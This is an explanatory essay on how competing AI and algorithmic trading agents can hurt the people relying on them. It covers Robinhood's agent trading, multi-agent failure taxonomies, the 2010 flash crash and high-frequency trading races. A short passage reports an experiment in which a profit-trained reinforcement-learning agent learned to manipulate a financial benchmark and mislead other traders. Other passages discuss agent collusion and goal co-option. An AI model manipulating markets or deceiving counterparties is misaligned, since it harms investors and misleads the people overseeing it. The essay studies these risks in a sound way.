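# Competing AI agents in trading, law and insurance, and how the people who depend on them can lose

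## How can competing AI agents harm the people who depend on them?

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Private investors can now let agents trade for them, and parties to negotiations, lawsuits and insurance claims are starting to use agents too. In each case the parties compete for the same money, so a good result for one agent can be a bad result for a person who relies on another. Most of the evidence comes from trading, which firms automated long before language models were used for it.

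### A saver sells some shares

A saver who needs cash tells her agent to sell 300 shares in a carmaker. The agent sends an order to an exchange, where a trading firm's agent buys the shares. The saver and the firm are the principals of their agents, meaning the people or firms the agents should act for. Each is also the other's counterparty, the party on the other side of a trade, bargain or dispute. Both may gain from the deal, since she wants cash and the firm expects to resell at a profit. But every cent added to the price goes from the firm to the saver. This makes the exchange a resource market, a setting in which parties compete for portions of something limited. A driver and an insurer negotiating a settlement are also in a resource market.

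The saver is invented, but her position is no longer unusual. In May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account (Robinhood, 2026). *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in late September the company began offering ready-made agents, running on OpenAI or Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. By the company's count, more than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents. Roberts also gives a figure of nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or about 200 per account, which seems too many to be completed trades. A customer can ask an agent in plain English to make a single purchase, or have it check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold.

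According to Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work*, customers review each trade unless they switch approvals off, so a customer who leaves them on has something closer to an assistant than to a full agent. The company's terms make the customer responsible for the agent's mistakes: "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". It is less clear whether courts would agree, and Roberts describes the law on agentic trading as still evolving.

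### Four ways to lose

The saver can lose money in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

An investor's AI agent may face a stronger one. Suppose she has told her agent to sell at the opening bell every Monday. A firm whose agent has detected the pattern can lower its offers just before the bell and buy for less. This is exploitation, in which one party gains at another's expense by using that party's predictable weakness.

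A person can lose by relying on a weak agent, such as one that sells 3,000 shares when told to sell 300, or acts on last week's news. Robinhood warns that agents can misinterpret instructions and use incomplete or outdated information. Strength is relative, and there is no sharp line between this kind of loss and exploitation. A rough test is whether the agent would still lose to a different counterparty. It would if it misplaced a decimal point, but a predictable agent loses only to a counterparty that can predict it.

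A competent agent may serve someone else's interests instead of the customer's. A provider that charges by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes, earns more from an agent that researches all night than from one that sells once and stops. This incentive is not evidence that any provider has acted on it, but it is a reason to care who checks the agents. Robinhood states that it does not supervise or audit the third-party agents that customers connect.

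A saver can also lose when every agent is loyal and capable, if thousands of them sell in the same minute. In the best-known case, the flash crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes.

The sections that follow test each of these four against the evidence.

### Orders, order books and market makers

Much of that evidence depends on how an exchange works. An exchange keeps an order book, which lists all the offers to buy and sell that are waiting at each price. A limit order is an instruction to trade only at a stated price or better. It joins the book and waits there until somebody accepts it or the sender cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the waiting offers, starting with the best price.

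Suppose the book holds offers to buy 100 of the carmaker's shares at $50.00, another 100 at $49.90 and 300 at $49.50. A market order to sell 300 shares uses up the two best offers and part of the third, and brings in $14,940. That is $60 less than 300 shares would bring in at the best price. A limit order at $49.90 guarantees at least that price for any shares sold, but only 200 would sell immediately and the other 100 may never sell.

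Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. Some are high-frequency traders, whose automated systems trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Their offers supply much of a market's liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. But market makers can cancel their offers at any moment. If they cancel the offers at $49.90 and $49.50 and the next one is at $40, the saver's market order brings in $13,000, even though her agent has done nothing different. Liquidity depends on what other firms' agents do, and it can disappear just when many people need it.

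### Written rules, trained behaviour and language models

The oldest trading agents follow rules that a person wrote, such as "sell if the price falls 5% below yesterday's close". Anyone with the code can work out what such an agent will do in a given situation, but it is harder to predict what will happen when the agent interacts with others.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning contains no such rule. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward (profit, say), and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. The developer chooses the reward, but the behaviour that training produces may surprise them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, and so misled other traders about the state of the market.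 FINRA, which oversees American brokerages, lists AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 report. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA warns that badly tuned reward functions could push agents towards decisions that hurt investors or markets.

Robinhood's customers use language-model agents. In these agents, a large language model, trained on huge quantities of text, reads the instruction and the market data and calls tools such as the brokerage's ordering system. The principal doesn't need to know how to program, but may give a vague instruction, such as "Sell if things look bad," which leaves the model to determine what counts as bad.

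Agents of the last two kinds are learned agents, which means their behaviour comes from training or experience rather than being written out by a person. The kinds overlap, because developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, and a language model can write a fixed trading rule and leave it running.

### Manheim's five failure modes

A designer can rarely write down an AI agent's real goal, so the agent pursues a metric that stands in for it. Even with a single agent, if it pursues the metric hard enough, its results stop matching the goal. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) argued that other agents can also cause this mismatch, by accident or on purpose. Manheim counts it as a multi-agent failure when an agent that could do well in some circumstances damages its own results because of what other agents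 do, and he distinguishes five modes of such failure.

Accidental steering occurs when several agents together move a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. In Manheim's simplest model, pushing the system past a threshold *a* harms the goal. Each agent *i* pushes by an amount αᵢ smaller than *a*, but the amounts add up to more than *a*. His market example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a biology textbook to tens of millions of dollars. This can happen without malice. Using invented figures, if one program sets its price at 0.99 times its rival's, and the rival sets its own at 1.25 times the first's, each round multiplies both prices by about 1.24. A $50 book then passes $20 million after 61 rounds.

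In a coordination failure, agents clash although their goals are compatible. Manheim models agents that bid for a fixed resource and receive portions of it in proportion to their bids. If all of them double their bids, each gets the same portion as before but has less money left to put the resource to use. He illustrates this with scientists competing for grants. In trading, two agents working for the same pension fund could bid against each other for one block of shares and raise the price the fund pays.

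The other three modes need an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent looks for situations where the victim's model of the market is wrong. Manheim's example is momentum ignition, in which a trader makes real trades to start a price movement, waits for other agents to respond by buying or selling, and profits from the resulting price change.

Input spoofing and filtering corrupt the evidence an agent receives. In spoofing, which is illegal, a trader posts orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them, so the order book shows demand that does not exist. Filtering hides true evidence, as when a trader uses a dark pool, a private venue that does not display orders to the rest of the market.

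Goal co-option is a cruder attack, in which the opponent controls a computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and changes the victim's reward, data or output. Manheim gives no market example, but an intruder could change the saver's order from 300 shares to 3,000 after her agent has issued it. A dishonest provider could do the same without breaking in.

Manheim writes that the potential for exploitation seems to grow with the simplicity of the agent, which bears directly on the saver. He expects that agents with more accurate models of their opponents will manipulate simple ones, and notes, following Anders Sandberg, that older and slower systems are more susceptible. This is plausible, but he supports it with toy models and examples and does not measure it. It is also somewhat at odds with his view that many of these failures are worse for sophisticated agents, and that the fairly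 rudimentary agents of 2019 had caused only minimal disruption. Perhaps simple agents often lose small sums while sophisticated ones fail rarely and badly, but settling this would require data.

His list also leaves out incompetence, such as an agent misreading its instructions, because that can happen without a second agent.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures differently, by whether the agents' objectives coincide and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

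Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective, like the pension fund's two bidders. Conflict arises when agents whose objectives differ but overlap fail to reach an available outcome that would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Legal disputes are a standard example, because both sides spend money on the fight that they could have divided between them. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when sellers keep prices high at the expense of buyers.

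If the saver gets a poor price because the other agent bargains better, but the sale goes through and nothing is wasted, money has only moved from one party to the other. That doesn't meet the definition of conflict, and it isn't miscoordination or collusion either. Hammond and colleagues call the underlying concern agentic inequality and list it among the ethical implications of multi-agent systems. For anyone who wants to know who ends up with the money, it is at least as important as the three failure modes.

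They also point out that when two principals' interests conflict, giving each a loyal agent can leave the dispute unresolved or speed it up.

Seven risk factors, which overlap, can bring these failures about:

- Information asymmetries: one agent has information that another lacks, which makes deception and failed bargains more likely.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or in their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.
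- Selection pressures: training and competition favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another enter feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: parties miss a mutually useful deal because neither can rely on the other's promise.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless systems acquires goals or abilities that none of them has alone.
- Multi-agent security: the presence of many agents opens new routes for attack.

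In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) had earlier described the general situation as one in which many people and institutions delegate to many AI systems. They argued that the combined behaviour of those systems could cause a catastrophe even if no single system caused it. They were writing about human extinction, a far larger harm than a trading loss, and did not predict that it would happen. They gave the First World War and the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as historical analogies for the pessimistic view that people might struggle to coordinate their use of such systems safely.

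## What happened in the flash crash of 2010, and who lost money?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell more than 5% in about five minutes and regained nearly all of it within half an hour. No news that afternoon explains such a fast fall and recovery. Computers did most of the trading. Many private investors sold shares at prices that lasted only moments. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the crash.

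*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of the crash, written jointly by the staffs of two American regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.

### A sale without a price limit

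Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 2.5%. Traders had withdrawn more than half of the morning's offers to buy E-minis, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. One E-mini is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that afternoon. Selling E-minis is a quick way to protect a large share portfolio, because the seller gains on the futures when the shares lose value.

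At 2:32 an asset manager began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance of this kind. The joint report does not name the seller, but press accounts identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

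The 9% rule is usually reasonable, because a seller that makes up a small, steady fraction of trading should not move the price much, and heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers. The rule fails when trading is heavy for some other reason.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to hold E-minis, and firms that bought E-minis while selling the matching shares. By about 2:41 the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. They rarely hold much more than that, so they began to sell too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold a net total of about 2,000 contracts, competing with the fund company's program, and the E-mini fell about 3%.

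High-frequency traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which the CFTC and SEC staffs called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all E-mini trading in that time, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. By 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

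At that moment the Chicago exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, as they were programmed to do when waiting orders were about to push the price more than six index points. Traders could still send, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then found a new starting price by auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and soon began to rise.

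The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while the price was recovering, so it sold faster during the recovery than during the fall. By 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the drop.

### How selling sped up the selling

The program sold more when trading volume rose, as if every trade showed that the market could absorb more. But when one high-frequency trader sells a contract to another, volume rises even though nobody new has agreed to hold it. The program's sales led to more of this trading, which raised the volume and caused the program to sell more in the next minute.

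A simplified calculation gives an idea of how strong the effect could be. Suppose other people trade *B* contracts a minute whatever happens, and each contract the program sells is resold *k* times before someone keeps it. If the volume in one minute is *V*, the program sells 0.09*V* contracts in the next, bringing that minute's volume to *B* + 0.09(1 + *k*)*V*.

With *B* at 50,000 and no reselling, volume settles at about 55,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells about 4,900 of them. If each contract the program sells is then resold five times, volume settles at about 109,000 a minute and the program sells about 9,800, twice as many. Volume settles unless *k*, the number of resales, exceeds about ten, in which case it grows every minute until the program has nothing left to sell.

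The figures for *B* and *k* are invented, and in a real market other traders' activity also rises when prices swing, so it is hard to say how much of the crash the 9% rule caused. Even a loop that settles down can do damage if the seller sells its contracts in minutes and buyers need hours to arrive.

### How shares came to trade at a penny

The fall reached individual shares partly through arbitrage firms, which profit from price gaps between markets. When the E-mini became cheap compared with the shares in the index, these firms bought E-minis and sold either the shares or exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). These trades helped the futures market absorb the selling, but also spread it to the share market.

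Some market makers then offered much worse prices, and others left the market altogether. Many had programmed their systems to stop trading after an abnormal price move, so that a person could check whether the data were wrong or the firm was taking on too much risk. This precaution is sensible for one firm, but many had taken it, and their systems stopped at about the same time.

Brokers and private venues ordinarily handled a large share of trades away from the public exchanges. During the crash, they passed the flood of sell orders on to the exchanges, where offers to buy were disappearing. Their share of trading fell from 30% to 10% at the height of the disruption, according to *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech Schapiro (2010) gave as chairman of the SEC.

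Market makers who had to keep an offer in the book at all times used to post "stub quotes" at prices they never expected anyone to accept, such as a cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. When the real offers for some shares vanished, market orders were filled at the stub prices, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from private investors' orders.

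### Why stop-loss orders sold at the bottom

A stop-loss order is an instruction to a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a chosen level. Investors use these orders to get out before a small loss becomes a large one. But once the price reaches that level, the usual kind of stop-loss order becomes a market order, which guarantees a sale but not the price.

Suppose the saver's carmaker trades at $50 at 2:40, and she has placed a stop at $45 on her 300 shares. On a normal afternoon she would sell at about $45. If the price falls past $45 when most market makers have withdrawn, her shares sell at the best remaining offer to buy, which might be $25. She receives $7,500 for shares that were worth $15,000 a few minutes earlier and would be worth nearly that much again by 3:08. Her sale also uses up an offer to buy, which pushes the price towards other people's stops.

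She could have added a limit, such as $43, below which her shares would not sell. That would have protected her on 6 May. But if the price had kept falling, her shares might never have sold, leaving her without the protection she wanted.

Schapiro estimated that the fall triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders between 2:30 and 3:00. If each had sold 10% below the day's closing price, she said, the investors would have lost more than $200 million. This figure is a hypothetical illustration, though it is often reported as the measured loss. Calculating the real total would require the price of every sale, excluding those the exchanges later cancelled.

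That evening, the exchanges chose which trades to cancel. According to the SEC, they cancelled trades made from 2:40 to 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. For a $50 share, that means $20 or less. The saver would have got her shares back if she had sold at $19, but not if she had sold at $25, half the earlier price. Some investors who received the worst prices therefore lost nothing in the end, while others who received less extreme prices bore the whole loss.

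Canceling trades helped some sellers but could hurt buyers. If a trader bought a collapsing share for $1 and resold it at $30 in the recovery, canceling only the first trade would leave the trader owing a share to the second buyer. Trading firms gave this risk as a reason for staying out of a falling market, since they could not tell which trades would be canceled. The rule may therefore have discouraged potential buyers.

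Most of the money that sellers lost went to buyers. Whoever bought at $25 and kept the shares until the close gained roughly what the saver lost. That buyer may not have planned anything or known why the shares were cheap. The saver lost partly because of her own agent, if such a simple order counts as one. It was a stop order without a limit, which is a poor instruction when there are almost no buyers, though it would have worked on almost any other afternoon.

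### Did the fund company's sale cause the crash?

The CFTC and SEC staffs treated the fund company's sale as the event that set off the fall in an already fragile market. The company, Waddell & Reed, disputed this before the staffs had finished their work. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off, and that the price rose during its sale. The price did rise during the second part of the sale. This shows that the market could absorb such selling once buyers had returned, but it is little evidence of how the sale affected the market while they were leaving.

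CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, also objected and said its systems had worked as designed. It called the sale a genuine hedge and noted that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. CME Group had a commercial interest in defending its systems, but its figures still need to be addressed.

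Volume is a poor measure of selling pressure, because a firm that buys 10,000 contracts and sells 10,000 raises volume without adding to the pressure. The fund company only sold. According to the joint report, between 2:32 and 2:45 investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while investors who were adding to theirs bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. The fund company's program accounted for 35,000 of that net selling, and other sellers accounted for the remaining 45,000. Without the program there might have been enough buyers, assuming everyone else had acted the same way. This resembles Manheim's accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system past a point that none of them would reach alone.

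Analysts also disagree about how the program traded. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund company's program only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers, and never sent orders that would trade immediately. If so, it could hardly have driven the price down by chasing the remaining bids. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers who studied the sale, found that half of the orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade immediately.

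### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people suspected high-frequency traders of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) checked this using unusually good data, the exchange's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010. The records identified the buyer's and seller's accounts for each trade. From the first three days, they picked out accounts that traded often but never built up large positions. They labelled the busiest ones High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers, then compared how each group traded from second to second before and during the crash.

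On ordinary days, the High Frequency Traders tended to buy in the seconds when prices rose and sell when prices fell, and they did the same when prices collapsed on 6 May. The slower Market Makers normally did the opposite, buying as prices fell, but their pattern changed that day. Over the four days, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. Their capacity to hold contracts was too small for a sale of that size and speed. In some economic models, market makers keep too little capacity for a rare flood of orders because it is costly to be present all the time, and this shortage is enough to cause a crash without bad news.

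It is harder to say whether the High Frequency Traders made matters worse. In a 2014 draft of the paper, the researchers wrote that these traders did not cause the crash "but contributed to it by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants", meaning they took the best available offers before slower traders could. The published abstract still includes the finding that their trading pattern did not change, but not the sentence about contributing. Both can be true, because selling into a falling price is harmless when there are many buyers but damaging when there are few, so traders who behave as usual can still deepen a crash. The data also don't show the offers to buy that firms cancelled, because they cover only completed trades.

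### Markets that came apart

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, emphasize the links between markets. A large seller of E-minis normally reaches buyers in other markets too, because arbitrage firms buy its E-minis and sell exchange-traded funds or shares to those buyers. If the arbitrage firms stop, the seller has only the buyers on its own exchange, and there may be few of them. Menkveld and Yueshen found evidence that these links broke down during the crash, and concluded that such a breakdown can be extremely expensive for the seller. If so, the people who lost money on 6 May probably included those whose savings the fund company managed, and whom the sale was meant to protect.

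This can be reconciled with the official account, in which arbitrage spread the selling from futures to shares. The firms may have spread the selling at first, then stopped as prices became unreliable.

According to a summary of the research in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, share prices had diverged between trading venues just before the crash, and the shares affected first were also the first to crash. That order of events fits the theory, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, in which market makers abandoned some shares earlier than others and their departure caused both the mismatched prices and the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen themselves call their evidence suggestive.

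### The trader in west London

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, or posting orders that he meant to cancel. His program placed several large orders to sell slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they stayed visible and almost never traded. Other traders' programs would respond to the apparent supply by lowering their prices, and he could profit from the fall. On 6 May 2010, these orders were worth up to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible offers to sell E-minis.

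The CFTC said that Sarao had contributed to the crash, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*. CME Group (2015) replied that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, but offered to look at new information. Its summary of the regulators' view is odd, because their joint report said the sale that triggered the crash took place in the futures market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

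The false orders he was guilty of placing may have helped to drive away buyers earlier in the afternoon, when the market was already thin, but it is much less likely that they were enough to cause the crash. He had switched off his program by about 2:41, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used the same technique on many other days without a crash.

### Quantitative funds in 2007 and Knight Capital in 2012

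Automated strategies can also fail together without a sudden fall in the whole market. In August 2007, many "quant" funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, lost heavily over three days while the main indexes moved much less. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy that buys recent losers and sells recent winners. It lost nearly 7% from 7 to 9 August and won back almost 6% on 10 August. They suggested that one large fund had needed cash and sold its holdings quickly, which hurt other funds whose rules had picked similar shares and led some of them to sell too. They inferred this from prices, because the funds keep their holdings secret. Investors whose funds sold during those three days missed the rebound, which returned much of the money to those whose funds held on.

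In 2012, Knight Capital, a large American market maker, suffered a heavy loss from its own software, without any contagion from other firms. It had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. On the morning of 1 August, that server began running an old, abandoned function, which sent out orders without accounting for the trades that had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought and sold some 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of the unwanted positions. Its shareholders bore most of the loss, and a rival took the company over the following year. The program would have lost money to almost anyone willing to trade, even if no one had tried to outwit it.

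### The 18,520 ultrafast events

Much smaller crashes happen far more often. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, found 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices from 2006 to 2011. In each one, the price moved more than 0.8% within a second and a half, changing at least ten times in a row in the same direction. Most people cannot react to such a move before it ends, so the researchers argued that fast programs must be responding to one another. In their model, many programs choose among only a few strategies, so they often crowd into the same one and the price jumps.

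Other researchers think one type of order, the "intermarket sweep order", explains most of these events. American rules generally prevent an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader can avoid the delay of checking by sending an intermarket sweep order. The exchange then fills the order at once from its own book, and the trader takes responsibility for any better prices at other exchanges. If the book is thin, one large order can push the price down ten levels in a few milliseconds, which looks like a crash in the data. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributed the small crashes mainly to aggressive use of these orders. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60% of the events studied, a single market order accounted for the largest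 part of the price change.

This weakens the argument from speed. A price can move too fast for people to react because many programs interact or because one program sends a clumsy order, and the price pattern alone does not show which happened. If a single order caused the move, whoever sent it is usually the main loser. The 18,520 events are therefore good evidence that thin order books are common, but much weaker evidence that interactions between machines often cause crashes.

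### Programs that did not learn

As far as the public record shows, the programs trading on 6 May followed rules that people had written. The fund company's program kept selling at 9% of trading volume while the price collapsed. Market makers' systems stopped trading at limits their owners had set. High-frequency firms keep their code secret, and some may have used statistical methods to design their strategies. But the steady pattern that Kirilenko and colleagues found gives no sign that these firms' programs were adapting to the crash as it happened.

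Simple agents that neither learn nor scheme can therefore ruin a market for other people, even when each follows its instructions. It is less clear how far this applies to agents that learn. The fund company could have replaced the 9% rule the next morning, but an agent trained on thousands of sales has no such rule to replace. It might learn to sell more slowly when offers to buy become scarce. It might also learn to sell at the first sign that others are about to, which would benefit its principal but hurt everyone who sells later.

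## Do fast trading algorithms take money from slower traders on ordinary days?

Yes, but they take very little on each trade. Fast firms make some of their money by reacting to public news a few millionths of a second before others can change their prices. The firms that lose these races recover the money by charging everyone else slightly more to trade. But automation has also made trading cheaper overall, so investors can lose money to the fastest firms and still pay less than they would have when people traded by hand.

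### How a stale quote costs a market maker five cents

Suppose a market maker values the carmaker's shares at $50.00. It offers to buy them at $49.99 and sell them at $50.01, so it earns a cent a share from anyone who accepts either offer. Then S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago. The carmaker's shares usually move with the index, so every firm that watches both markets now values them at $50.06.

The offer to sell at $50.01 is now a stale quote, meaning it no longer reflects public news. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while fast traders send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a fast trader's order for 100 shares arrives first, the fast trader gains 5 cents a share, or $5 in total, and the market maker loses the same amount. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before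 a system reacts.

All the firms saw the futures move, so the winner knew nothing that the loser didn't. Even if every firm had identical equipment, the exchange would still process one message first. The market maker would usually lose that race, because it is one firm trying to cancel its offer while several others try to buy.

The market maker has to recover the $5 from other customers. Let *J* be the jump in the share's value, *s* the market maker's margin on an ordinary trade, and *n* the number of ordinary trades of the same size between snipes. The market maker earns *ns* on these trades and loses *J* − *s* on the snipe, so it breaks even when *ns* = *J* − *s*, or *s* = *J*/(*n* + 1). With a jump of 6 cents and five ordinary trades per snipe, the margin has to be 1 cent. The saver who sells 300 shares at $49.99 therefore gives up $3, which passes through the market maker to the sniper.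 A real margin also covers staff, computers and losses to traders with private information, so races account for only part of it.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The size of that part is hard to measure because an exchange's usual records list only the orders that entered the book and the trades that followed. They omit messages that arrived too late to have any effect, so they don't show who lost each race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses records that include these messages. The London Stock Exchange supplied about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange after a legal request from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. They covered 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

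The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same offers in the same share, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. At least one had to be trying to trade, not just to cancel an offer. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The longest gap allowed averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and was never more than 500.

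By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, one or two pairs a day would have arrived close enough together for a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. A day's races in one share lasted 0.043 seconds in total but made up about 22% of the day's trading by value.

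Six firms won 82% of the races. Traders outside those six had posted 58% of the offers taken in races, so on balance money moved from slower firms to faster ones. But the fast firms also took each other's offers. Four of the six mainly took other people's offers, and 17% of all trading in races consisted of those four taking offers from the other two.

The average race was worth about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. The winnings came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading outside races. At that rate, the saver's $15,000 sale would cost her about 80 cents. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that investors would pay 17% less for liquidity if the races stopped. That figure depends on how far apart two messages can be and still count as a race. It is 7% with a limit of 50 microseconds and 42% with a limit of 3 milliseconds.

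"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that the total at stake in races between fast traders is about £60 million a year in British shares and $4.8 billion in shares worldwide in 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the worldwide figure. That figure is rough. It applies the London rate to countries whose markets work differently, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. The total is not all profit, because firms spend heavily on microwave links, special hardware and space next to the exchange to stay ahead. If they all become faster by the same amount, this spending doesn't change any firm's place in the race.

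Aquilina and colleagues concluded that ordinary households need not worry about these costs when they decide how to save. That seems right for someone who sells shares a few times a year. A pension fund that trades $10 billion of shares a year would lose about $530,000 at the same rate, but that is a small amount for each member.

### Who lost to high-frequency traders in Chicago

The London study sorted firms by speed, so it does not show how private investors fared. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) used the same kind of E-mini records as Kirilenko and colleagues, with buyers and sellers identified. In its data for August 2010, three months after the flash crash, 65 high-frequency traders together accounted for 54% of trading and earned $23.6 million, before paying for staff and most of their equipment.

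To find out who had lost that money, the researchers compared the price of each trade with the market price shortly afterwards (the draft gives the interval as ten seconds in one place and a minute in another). They called a high-frequency firm aggressive if it started at least 60% of its trades by accepting a waiting offer, passive if it started fewer than 20% that way, and mixed otherwise. The table gives the average short-term loss per contract. Each contract was worth about $50,000.

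| Who lost | To aggressive firms | To mixed firms | To passive firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders (under 20 contracts a day) | $3.49 | $4.42 | $5.05 |
| Large investors who held positions overnight | $1.92 | $0.18 | gained $0.62 |
| Slower market makers | $2.64 | $1.95 | $0.75 |
| All other traders | $2.49 | $1.92 | $1.79 |

Of all traders, small traders did worst against every kind of high-frequency firm. But they also lost $4.25 a contract to the slower market makers, so speed can't be the whole explanation. Their losses to high-frequency firms probably combine two different costs. Passive firms mostly waited for others to accept their offers, so small traders who dealt with them had usually chosen to trade at once and paid the normal price for doing so. Aggressive firms mostly accepted offers that were already waiting, so the small traders on the other side had often left an order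 in the book. Only this second loss looks like sniping, and it averaged $3.49 a contract, or 0.007% of the contract's value.

Small traders supplied less than 2% of the aggressive high-frequency firms' short-term gains. The largest share, 37%, came from a broad group of medium-sized traders that probably included hedge funds and brokers. Another 33% came from mixed high-frequency firms.

A few firms kept most of the money. The average aggressive firm made about $45,000 a day, but the median was about $14,500. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' shares of profit, which gives 1 if one firm earns everything and 0.33 if three firms earn equal amounts. The aggressive firms scored 0.32, with no clear decline over the next two years. New aggressive firms were more likely than established ones to drop out. Being faster than rivals seems to matter a great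 deal. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) found that the relatively faster firms in Swedish share trading earned significantly more.

The Chicago figures come from an unrefereed draft and changed between versions. In a version from three months earlier, Baron and colleagues counted only 31 high-frequency traders and put their profits for a month at more than $29 million. A short-term loss is also not always a bad result, because a fund that loses $2 on a contract in the first minute may still benefit from the protection the contract provides a month later.

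### Spoofing and momentum ignition

Unlike sniping, which profits from true information, spoofing and momentum ignition depend on misleading traders whose programs draw conclusions from what other traders do.

The programs that Sarao misled treated many sell orders as a sign that the price would fall, which is reasonable when the orders are genuine. Momentum ignition works on programs that predict a run of purchases will continue. It requires real trades, so the manipulator can lose money if nobody follows. His trades may also look just like those of an investor who wants the shares, which makes intent difficult to prove.

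The direct victims can be sophisticated firms. A saver's agent that never looks at the order book can't be fooled by it, but it may trade while the price is wrong, which could hurt or help the saver.

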